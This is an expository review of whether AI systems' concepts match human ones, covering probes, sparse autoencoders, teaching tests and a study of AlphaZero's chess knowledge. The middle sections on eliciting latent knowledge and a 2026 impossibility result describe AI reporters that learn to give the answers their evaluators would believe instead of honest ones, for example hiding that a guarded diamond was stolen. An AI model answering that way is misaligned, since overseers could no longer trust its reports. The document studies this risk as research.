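Whether the imaginary AI shares our concepts depends on the test. Li and colleagues require a simple function from the representation to the concept, and by that standard the AI lacks the concept "company" altogether. If using the word correctly is enough, the AI has the concept perfectly. Coverage of human concepts could therefore be near 0% or near 100% for the same system. In the everyday sense of "know", ozziegooen seems to be right that the AI knows what people mean.

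The example is weak evidence of what real systems will be like, because it gives the AI unlimited computing power. A real system has to use summaries, and the example doesn't show whether they would be the ones humans use.

### Prediction can be harder than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) challenges the idea that a model of human text can know only what people have written. It argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find its factors to predict the rest of the line, which is much harder than multiplying.

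Pretraining rewards this ability because it penalises a model by −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next. Suppose the primes on the list have five digits and appear in random order. There are 8,363 five-digit primes, so a model that can learn nothing from the product has to spread its probability over all of them, for a penalty of about 13 bits. A model that can factor the product can narrow the next number to two candidates, for a penalty of 1 bit. The factoring model's penalty is therefore about 12 bits lower on every line, even if no human reader could factor the numbers in their head.

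Yudkowsky gives several less artificial examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental results that the scientists may not have been able to predict. A songwriter may take an hour over a verse that the model has to predict immediately. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowledge that the person lacks.

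This argument is compatible with Shalizi's point that ideal pretraining yields a perfect copy of the distribution of human writing. A perfect copy has to match what people write after every opening, including when they give a very large product and then list its factors. To do that, it would have to factor numbers that nobody can factor. Its writing would look human, but producing it would take abilities far beyond ours. So the training target does not by itself limit a model's knowledge to the human level.

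Yudkowsky goes further and says that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object that human ability isn't the ceiling for a person's task either, since someone cleverer would do better at it. They also object that the perfect score on a task is a poor guide to the score a limited system will reach. Defenders reply, and Yudkowsky confirms, that his argument is only about the direction of training, which keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes human ability.

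On that reading, the argument is sound but its conclusion is modest. A model with limited capacity will mostly learn what lowers its average penalty, and lists of primes are too rare on the internet to affect that average much. Some text also depends on events that nobody could work out from the preceding words, so no amount of intelligence would help predict it. Experiments are needed to determine how far real models get beyond the people who wrote their training text.

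Yudkowsky's argument gives less support to the idea that models will think in alien concepts. A model that factors 8,633 is using the concept of a prime number, which people have had since antiquity. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, adds that people are predictors too, of what they will sense next. If that is right, we can't tell whether a system's thinking resembles ours just from the fact that it learned by prediction. The knowledge that Yudkowsky's argument makes most likely may be about people, such as patterns in our errors that we have never noticed.

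### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. That data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. Silver and Sutton expect the next systems to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. This data improves as the system does, because a more capable system attempts harder things.

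Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more, about a thousand for each human proof, by interacting with software that checks proofs.

The source of the reward is central to Silver and Sutton's argument. When a human expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which measure the action's consequences. A system that designs materials, for example, might get its reward from their measured strength. People can still provide grounded rewards, such as by eating a cake and reporting that it tastes good, rather than judging the recipe by reading it.

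Silver and Sutton also expect experience to change how systems reason. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that a system could discover more efficient ones. A system that learned only from human reasoning would inherit its errors. One trained on expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have explained it by Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems must do the same.

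This is a strong argument that the limits of human data need not limit AI, and part of the forecast has already come true with reasoning systems trained by reinforcement learning. It is a weaker argument that AI will form concepts people could not share. Physicists have also learned from experiment, and each new theory became human knowledge that students now learn. AlphaProof has to write its proofs in a formal language that people designed, about objects that people defined. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver compared the new approach to a baby exploring its world, but babies, whose brains and senses are like ours, grow up with much the same concepts as everyone else.

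Reinforcement learning may also make systems less likely to converge at all. In pretraining, models learn from much the same text, which gives them a common target, but in reinforcement learning each system learns from its own attempts. If a method happens to work early on, the system practices it more and may never try the alternatives, so small accidents can grow into lasting differences between systems. As developers devote more of their computing power to this kind of training, evidence of convergence from pretrained models may become a poorer guide to future systems.

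The argument is plausible, but an odd habit a system picks up by accident isn't necessarily knowledge. A system stuck on a mediocre method has diverged from people without going beyond them. A demanding reward may also force different systems towards the same methods, since a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, however a system finds them.

### AIs that agree with each other

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects powerful AIs to converge on ways of modelling the world that are similar to each other but unlike ours. The commenter argues that predictions made with human concepts have a certain amount of error, and that an AI would have to use other concepts to predict with much less. On this view, every ontology accurate enough would be far from the human one, either fairly simple but different or very complex.

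On this view, AIs should become more like each other as they become more capable, and eventually less like people. An AI could still understand us very well by modeling how people see the world, including their mistakes, much as a historian can work out what a medieval astronomer would have predicted without believing that the sun goes round the earth.

A finding that large models increasingly resemble one another would fit the commenter's view as well as it fits natural abstraction, though people often take it as evidence for natural abstraction. Researchers can tell the two views apart only by comparing models with people. The commenter's prediction conflicts with the argument about reinforcement learning, which implies that AIs will drift from one another as well as from us.

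Inferring a wholly different ontology from lower error is a weak step in the argument. Physics has become far more accurate since Newton, yet physicists still use the concept of a planet because calculating with fields would take too long. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also implies that, where people already predict well, a better ontology would contain the information in any human concept that is a natural latent, though that information might be hard to extract.

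### Olah's curve

Both camps could be right at different times if Olah's guess about how concepts change with ability is correct. As *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes it, very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, just multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Somewhat larger networks are confusing. More capable models would then develop clear, human concepts, and past human level their concepts would become alien.

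The confusing stage supposedly occurs because weak models lack the capacity to express the full concepts they need. Image networks often detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two detectors into one for dogs facing either way. A network without the capacity for all of these detectors might instead detect something like "furry texture near a dark spot", which picks out many dogs but also some rugs. Researchers would find such a detector hard to interpret because people have no word for what it detects. A network with more capacity can represent the full concept of a dog.

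Olah's evidence was his experience that more advanced networks are easier to interpret. Hubinger mentions two image classifiers, AlexNet (2012) and the more interpretable InceptionV1 (2014). InceptionV1 has more layers than AlexNet but far fewer weights, so if capacity explains the difference in interpretability, capacity can't simply mean the number of weights.

Limited capacity also explains only the first part of the curve, not why concepts would become alien later. A possible explanation for the later part is that once a network has all the human concepts that help with its task, any further improvement has to come from other concepts. This is close to the commenter's argument about prediction error and has the same weakness. Hubinger thinks the final drop in interpretability may reflect the limits of an unaided human observer and might not occur for people with AI assistance. He also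 warns that the account is his interpretation of Olah.

If the curve is right, people who expect convergence and people who expect alien concepts could both cite good evidence, because the first group is describing models below human level and the second is describing models above it. The turning point would also come at different times in different subjects. A model might have passed it in chess while its concepts of biology were still becoming more human. So evidence from a subject in which models are weaker than people can't refute the second half of the curve, though researchers have since tested parts of the curve on image networks.

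### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes what could go wrong if an AI's world-model did not match ours. Its main example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and works out what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted videos people like.

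A video can look fine even when the diamond is gone, because a thief might leave a convincing fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the trick in its calculations, so it has information that the people watching need but cannot see. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions using what the predictor has worked out.

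They represent both world-models as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached. A person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. Translation is easy in this case because the reporter can check each point until it finds the diamond, then look up which of the person's descriptions fits that point.

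Let z be everything the predictor has worked out, v the video it predicts and a the sequence of actions. Two reporters are possible:

Direct translator: answer = T(z)

Human simulator: answer = S(v, a)

The reporter could be a translator T, which converts the predictor's own variables into human terms, or a simulator S, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer, and in those cases T(z) = S(v, a), so both get the same score. But when a trick is good enough to fool people, the translator reports that the diamond has gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the simulator scores better because it copies them.

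Training might also favour the simulator because it can be simpler than the translator. To imitate human judgement, a reporter needs a copy of the human world-model, whose size does not depend on the predictor. A translator has to convert between the human model and the predictor's, and the two can grow further apart. If the predictor represents the world as molecules, the translator needs a rule for identifying a diamond from its molecules, and the rule becomes longer if the predictor uses atoms or fields instead. The translator may eventually become more complicated than a complete imitation of a person, and a training method biased towards simple solutions will then produce the imitation.

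Christiano and colleagues look for ways to make training favour a translator over a simulator. Penalising reporters that use a lot of computation seems more promising than penalising complicated ones, because a translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what happened, while a simulator has to reason afresh from the video. But this helps only if the training questions are hard enough for the saved computation to matter, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone could construct such questions.

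People could also be taught what the predictor knows, perhaps with help from AI systems that speed up science. Christiano and colleagues' objection to this is also a reason to expect a growing body of knowledge that only AI has. Training adjusts a network's weights in whatever way improves its predictions, while scientists revise their picture of the world in ways they understand. There is no reason for both processes to acquire the same knowledge equally easily. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People could end up with excellent predictions about biology but little understanding of the reasons for them.

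It is unclear how likely such a mismatch is. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and they do not think an AI that reasons in terms of fundamental physics is very likely. They also consider an AI that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's methods wouldn't look to a person like abstractions of any kind. They see hints of this in language models, which contain some structures that researchers recognise and many that they don't. But they acknowledge that these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has identified yet.

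### The impossibility result of 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the human simulator is a danger even when the AI and its developers have the same concepts. They describe the world as variables with causal links, and assume that the AI's subjective model uses the same variables as the real environment. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. The developers can reward an answer based only on what an evaluator believes about it.

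One example is an AI that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty. During training an engineer checks the labels and is always right, so training equally rewards a policy of reporting whether the code works and a policy of reporting what the engineer would think. Later the AI sees code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and the two policies give different labels.

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this situation. The first says that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. This holds for almost all environments in which the AI's answer affects only its reward. The second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor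 any of the AIs that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It establishes that perfect answers on the training questions can't guarantee honest answers to harder ones, but it gives no probability that training will go wrong. Much of this conclusion is already contained in the assumption that the training method has no preference. Real methods do have preferences, for instance for functions that are easy for a network to learn, and these could favour honesty or work against it. Developers might also use interpretability tools to reward what happens inside the network, which the theorem does not rule out.

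Friedl and colleagues set aside the mismatch that ARC feared most, and note that it may be unclear what an honest answer is when a question refers to something with no counterpart in the AI's world-model. But the simpler problem they study is enough to distort any estimate of what an AI knows. A model that has learned to give its evaluators' answers will appear to know what they know and to share their mistakes. Anyone who measured its knowledge by asking it questions would find a large overlap with human knowledge, even if it knew much that people did not.

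## How overlap can be measured, and what each view predicts

Because a model may give the answers its evaluators would give, researchers need measures of overlap that don't rely on asking it. They can train a probe to detect a chosen human concept in a network's representations. A sparse autoencoder splits the representations into features without a preset list of concepts, and people or language models name the features afterwards. In a teaching test, a person or a second network studies examples of something the first network knows, and researchers check whether the learner improves.

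### Probes

To build a probe, researchers first write the concept as a function that gives a number for every input. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, one function gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others come from the scoring code of Stockfish, another chess engine, and rate things like king safety and the mobility of the pieces. The probe then tries to predict that number, c, from the representation z at one layer of the network:

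ĉ = w · z + b

Here w contains one weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. (For a yes-or-no concept, a further step turns the result into a probability.) Each AlphaZero layer has 16,384 numbers, so a probe fitted to 100,000 positions could easily pick up accidents of those positions. The researchers guarded against this by penalising large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and by scoring the probe on 30,000 positions it had not seen:

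r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

In this formula c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The probe is deliberately simple, because a powerful enough one could work out Stockfish's score from the bare board, and its success would not be evidence about AlphaZero. Even a linear probe needs controls, and the AlphaZero researchers used two. In the first, they trained the probe on the raw input instead of a layer. The network computes each layer from the input, so a layer cannot add information and can only make it easier to read. The number of pieces on the board is already easy to read from the input, so a high score for piece count deep in the network is not evidence of learning. In the second control, they trained the probe to predict a random number for each position, which tests whether it can fit arbitrary targets.

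Researchers who study language models turn the second control into a measure called selectivity, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Accuracy alone can be misleading. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) reports that parts of speech could be read about as accurately from a random representation as from one layer of a trained language model, though selectivity was much higher for the trained layer. Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels, which made it look unselective. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, accuracy on the random labels fell substantially. The trained representation had therefore been helping with the random labels too, presumably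 because it made individual words easy to tell apart.

A probe can score well on both controls even if the network doesn't use the concept. Suppose a chess network tracked only how far each pawn had advanced. Advanced pawns are often passed pawns, so a probe for "passed pawn" would do fairly well even though the network lacked that concept. Testing on unseen positions would not expose the mistake if the same correlation held there. A network might also represent a concept without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data in which a linguistic property, such as tense, didn't help with the task. Probes could detect the property about equally well in both.

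To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the output changes. This is hard in chess because changing one concept can change others. For example, if a queen is pinned against its king, moving the queen out of danger also exposes the king to check. Researchers can edit the network's internal representation directly, but the result may be one that no real position would produce, and the network's behaviour may then make little sense.

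Low scores are just as hard to interpret. A network might record the threat to a queen separately for each square, while a probe trained to use few weights reads only the squares where queens are usually in danger, and so misses some of the information the network holds. When a probe fails to predict Stockfish's score for threats, AlphaZero may not account for threats, or it may weigh them differently than Stockfish does.

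In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a chess network of grandmaster strength for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes' accuracy was about 80–85% in early layers but fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, where guessing would score about 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. However, the study compares layers within one trained network, so it doesn't show that the network became less human as it learned. AlphaZero's later layers show a similar drop for a few concepts, including threats. The researchers there suggest that the network either discards the information after using it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Discarding it would make sense, since the last layers mainly serve to select a move.

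Lomasov and colleagues also ran a harder version of the held-out test. They trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, which shuffles the starting back-rank pieces. Accuracy for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) fell from 84% to 72%, so at least some of the original accuracy came from patterns specific to ordinary chess. It isn't clear whether the probe or the network relied on those patterns, since the network plays Chess960 much worse.

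### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning their own dictionary of directions. They rest on the idea that a network can store more features than its representation has numbers, provided that only a few features are active at once. If x is a representation, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

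where each d is a direction in the dictionary and each z says how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the approximation close while keeping most of the z's at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose representations contain 2,304 numbers. Only 80 to 320 features were active at a time.

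The features come without names, so a researcher finds the passages that activate a feature most and looks for what they have in common. Language models now do much of this work and also help to score it. *Tree SAE* (2026) showed a language model examples that activate a feature, then asked it to rank other examples by how strongly they would activate that feature. If the ranking is accurate, the feature follows a pattern that the language model can recognise.

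A good label is weaker evidence of a learned concept than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. Their features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for those of normal autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores even when the language model had random weights and had learned nothing. One explanation is that text already has a structure people recognise, and a random network preserves much of it. A good label may therefore describe the text more than anything the network has learned.

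Autoencoders can also reconstruct representations well while missing most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found the common features and missed the rare ones. If a network's AI-only concepts apply mainly in unusual situations, an autoencoder will probably miss those too.

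### The part that autoencoders leave out

People sometimes use the share of variance that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct as a rough guide to how much of a network they don't understand. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) left about 15% unexplained in Gemma-2-2B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a range from 6% in the first layer of a language model to 53% in layer 22.

Some very low figures for unexplained variance are misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models in which a few numbers in the representation are enormous, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. An autoencoder can score well by reproducing that direction while doing worse on everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoder explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.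 Across their models, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Removing the main direction before training the autoencoder cut Qwen's share by about a third, to about 22%.

The lowest credible figures come from models of measurements. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports remainders of 2.7% and 8.4% for two models that summarise data about the Earth's surface, with 16 active features per pixel, compared with 22% and 47% for autoencoders with random directions. These figures are for the models' final outputs, so they are hard to compare with figures for a language model's inner layers.

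None of these remainders measures AI-only knowledge. The unexplained part may include human concepts that don't fit the autoencoder's formula, and the explained part may include features that nobody can name. Variance is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a rare but valuable concept adds very little to it. Researchers can't count a network's concepts by counting its features either. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from one Llama model shared only about 30% of their features.

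A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, comes closer to measuring how much human language can describe. One part writes an English description of a representation, and a second part tries to rebuild the representation from that description alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). Whatever the second part can't rebuild is information that the English description didn't convey.

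*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that explained about 80% of the variance. But its descriptions quoted an average of about 11 consecutive words or word-pieces from the text the model was reading. A reconstructor given only the last 12 words or word-pieces, with no description, explained 64%, so the full system explained about 16 of the 36 percentage points that the raw text left unexplained. The researchers don't consider the copying a major problem at present, because the descriptions did well on other tests. But it is a problem for measuring overlap, since repeating what a model has just read doesn't show that anyone understands what the model computed from it.

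### Teaching tests

Teaching tests don't require anyone to name a concept. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's representations that might be concepts, and collected chess positions that illustrated each one. They trained a student network on those positions and compared its progress with training on random positions. Only concepts that helped the student passed, and this removed 97.6% of the candidates. (They also used a novelty score to remove concepts already present in human games.)

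The researchers then taught some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then tried a further set. All four scored higher afterwards, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who noticed that AlphaZero often plays surprising quiet moves could score better by looking for them, without learning the particular concept.

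Even so, a well-controlled teaching test could show that a piece of AI-only knowledge is useful and within human reach, which the other methods can't do. It is much worse at measuring how much AI-only knowledge there is. The discarded 97.6% may have been mostly noise, or may have included real concepts that a student network couldn't learn from a modest number of examples.

### Finding what one looks for

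Methods that search for human concepts tend to find them. Schut and colleagues criticize most interpretability research for trying to fit everything machines know into the knowledge they share with people. They argue that even players who study AlphaZero's games for new ideas see the games "through the lens of H", where H stands for human knowledge.

Probes are the clearest case of bias toward human concepts. If researchers list human concepts and find 95% of them in a network, they have estimated coverage but not the shared fraction, because they tested only for human concepts. The late checkpoint in the earlier invented table would score 95% in such a study, despite a shared fraction of 19%. Autoencoders are less restricted at first, but the bias returns when someone has to label the features in human words. Similarity scores compare whole sets of representations without labels, but they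 don't show which concepts two systems share.

Searching an AI for human concepts is still worthwhile because the search could fail to find them. Researchers learn most when at least one of the competing views gives them good reason to expect that result.

### What each view predicts

The table compares the convergence view, the limitation view (that models mostly reorganise human text) and the stronger claim, labelled "far beyond", that AI systems will come to rely on concepts people lack.

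| | Convergence | Limitation | Far beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of human concepts late in training | Stays high, even above human level | Stays high in models trained on human text | Rises at first, then falls above human level |
| Share of representations that human labels explain | Large, and grows as tools improve | Large in models trained on human text | Shrinks as systems become more capable |
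| Systems trained without human data | Rediscover most human concepts in their subject | No clear prediction, since there is no text to reorganise | Find some human concepts and many others |
| Whether people can learn what is new | Usually, given time and good teaching | Yes, because little of it is truly new | Often not, even when they can check it |
| Whether new results use known ideas | Mostly, with some new concepts that people then adopt | Almost always | Less and less often |

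The columns overlap, and some researchers, including Silver and Sutton, don't fit neatly into one. All three views predict that a model trained on human text will have many human concepts, since even a model with alien concepts would need to predict how people use human ones.

### How much a finding should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one view over another. It is the probability of the finding if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds between the views by this ratio gives the new odds. The probabilities below are invented.

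Suppose a probe finds a human concept in a text-trained language model. This might have a probability of 0.9 under convergence and 0.8 under far beyond:

0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1

Someone who thought the two views equally likely would move from 50% to about 53% in favour of convergence. Now suppose that human concepts become less readable once a system passes human level. That might have a probability of 0.1 under convergence and 0.5 under far beyond:

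0.5 / 0.1 = 5

The same person would move from 50% to about 83% confidence that AI knowledge will go far beyond human knowledge. About fourteen independent findings of the first kind would outweigh one of the second. But concepts found in language models wouldn't be independent, because the models learn from much the same text. If researchers looked for the fall and didn't find it, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, in favour of convergence.

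Measurement flaws also weaken the evidence. Suppose that, whichever view is right, there is a separate 30% chance that readability falls only because the network stores the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probability of seeing a fall then becomes 0.37 under convergence and 0.65 under far beyond, and the ratio between them drops from 5 to about 1.8. Researchers could recover some of the lost strength by checking whether a more flexible probe can still read the concept.

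The most informative cases are therefore systems that outperform people and systems that learned without human data. Only systems that outperform people can show whether readability falls above human level. If a system that learned without human data has human concepts, they can't have come from human text, so they support convergence in a way that the same concepts in a language model don't. AlphaZero learned without human data, and it outperforms people when its network is combined with a search through possible moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives similar reasons for choosing to study it.

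## AlphaZero: chess learned without human games

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched millions of positions per second and judged them using knowledge that human experts had programmed into it. AlphaZero taught itself chess, starting with random weights and the rules of the game. In 2017 it won a match against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the time, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* recounts. Two groups of researchers, with several members in common, have since searched AlphaZero's network, the first for concepts that people already have and the second for concepts that people lack.

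### The network and the search

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. It has 20 main layers, each of which adds its own calculation to the previous layer's output.

The search uses the network to look ahead. It follows moves that the network rates as promising, evaluates the positions they lead to, and spends more time on the moves that turn out well. In these training runs, AlphaZero ran 800 of these explorations before each move.

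AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Its search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so each training step adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The same step brings the network's estimate of the game's result closer to the actual result. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network a better target. Each step used 4,096 positions from the latest million, and after every 1,000 steps the newest version of the network began producing the games. Nothing in this process rewards play or representations for resembling a person's.

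The first games were random, and they taught the network little more than which of its 4,672 possible outputs were legal moves.

### Material first, king safety later

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and eight co-authors, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied AlphaZero's neural network, without its search, over a million training steps. They took positions from 100,000 human games and tested for concepts from the Stockfish 8 engine, plus 116 of their own, mostly specific features such as forks, pins and pawn structures. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer of many checkpoints. The results show which concepts the network learned, when it learned them, and in which layers they appeared.

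Most concepts were hard to read from the early checkpoints, and many became much easier to read at around 32,000 steps. One example is Stockfish's total score, which combines all its separate evaluations of a position. An earlier and longer version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that predictions of this score began to improve substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe at the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the score's variance. The improvement levelled off at about 128,000 steps, with most of the training still to come.

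A network may contain a concept without using it, so the researchers also asked how well human concepts could predict the network's own estimate of the result. They fitted this formula at each checkpoint:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a human score for the position, each w is the weight that score receives, and the tanh function maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. When the formula used six of Stockfish's scores, the weights for material (the value of each side's pieces) and space (how much of the board a side controls) were clearly nonzero after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became clearly nonzero only after 8,000 steps and did not grow substantially until about 32,000.

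The researchers also tried the formula using only the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 steps, the weights had come close to the piece values in beginners' books, although nobody had told AlphaZero that pieces have values. This is still a correlation, since the formula summarises the network's estimates without showing how the network calculates them.

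Kramnik described the same sequence from the games alone. The researchers gave him 100 games for each of three pairings of checkpoints. He thought the network at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps, which won all 100 games against it, had a solid grasp. In his view, the version at 64,000 steps mainly stood out for its understanding of king safety, and the one at 128,000 steps was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. Kramnik co-wrote the study, but he formed these opinions before seeing any of its other results, including those from the probes, so the agreement is some evidence for the sequence.

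His other observation has less support. He suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before slower positional play. The researchers tested this by playing checkpoints against each other from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. The version at 64,000 steps was stronger than the one at 32,000 by an estimated 365 Elo points (the chess rating scale) from the sharp openings and 343 from the quiet ones. For the next doubling of training, the figures were 152 and 123. The differences between sharp and quiet openings are slight, and the quiet openings also produced more draws (58% against 34% in the second comparison), which tends to shrink the estimated gap between two players regardless of their skills.

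### What the probes could not read

The probes could not reconstruct any complex concept perfectly. They could not read a few concepts at any layer or checkpoint, and they read others poorly even at best, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Disproportionately many of these failures involved pawns. The researchers suspect that the penalty on the probes' weights was part of the cause, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

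The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest from the true value. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Usually the position was halfway through an exchange of queens, with White about to take back. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore this because Stockfish automatically searches further when pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange, so its network has to do some of the looking ahead when it evaluates a position. This difference in search explains, in terms any chess player can understand, a mismatch that could have looked like an alien judgement.

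Most of what the network contains has not been explained in this way. The researchers also broke each layer's representations into 36 recurring patterns without using a list of concepts, an approach similar in spirit to a sparse autoencoder. Some of the 720 patterns across all layers were easy to interpret. One in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. But most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

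The study is therefore evidence about coverage but not about the shared fraction. The unexplained patterns could be concepts that people lack, intermediate calculations of no wider interest, or human concepts that nobody has recognised in this form.

The choice of positions may also have favoured human concepts. The researchers used positions from human games so that the test would be the same at every checkpoint. But people reached those positions by thinking in human concepts, and a probe might do worse on the stranger positions that arise when AlphaZero plays itself.

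### Late checkpoints and deep layers

AlphaZero fits the first half of Olah's curve well, since human concepts became readable as its play improved. For the second half, in which concepts become alien, the evidence from late in training is mixed.

For many concepts, readability rose over the first ten layers or so and then stayed level. It also levelled off as training continued. Two of Stockfish's scores instead eventually became harder to read, as the second half of the curve predicts. The score for threats became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder in the strongest versions. The material score became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

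But both probes tested for Stockfish 8's formulas, which adjust material for the position and weight threats by seriousness in Stockfish's own way. A network that learned to judge these things better would move away from Stockfish's scores without losing the concepts. Probes for more specific facts support this reading. In the trained network, they detected with high accuracy whether the player to move could capture the enemy queen. They also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which became easier to detect all the way through the network.

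Stockfish's score for imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, was readable in AlphaZero's early layers but less so in later ones. This was true at every stage of training, so AlphaZero's growing strength can't explain it. The score also had almost no weight in predicting the network's estimate of the game's result. Presumably the network made little use of it.

A decline in deep layers, like the one Lomasov and colleagues found, is different from a decline late in training. The AlphaZero researchers say the later layers may be selecting a move or computing features that were not on the researchers' list. Only computing unlisted features would be evidence of unfamiliar concepts.

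It's also unclear whether the network had passed human level, because the probes were applied to it without the search. So the two late declines are weak evidence for the second half of Olah's curve, and the flat readings elsewhere are weak evidence against it.

### Different runs, and five centuries of human play

The researchers repeated the probing on a second training run, which started from different random weights, and found that the concepts developed very consistently across the two. This suggests that AlphaZero's concepts didn't depend on accidents early in training. The match between runs is less impressive than the match with human concepts, because the two runs shared an architecture and training method, while a human brain shares neither with AlphaZero.

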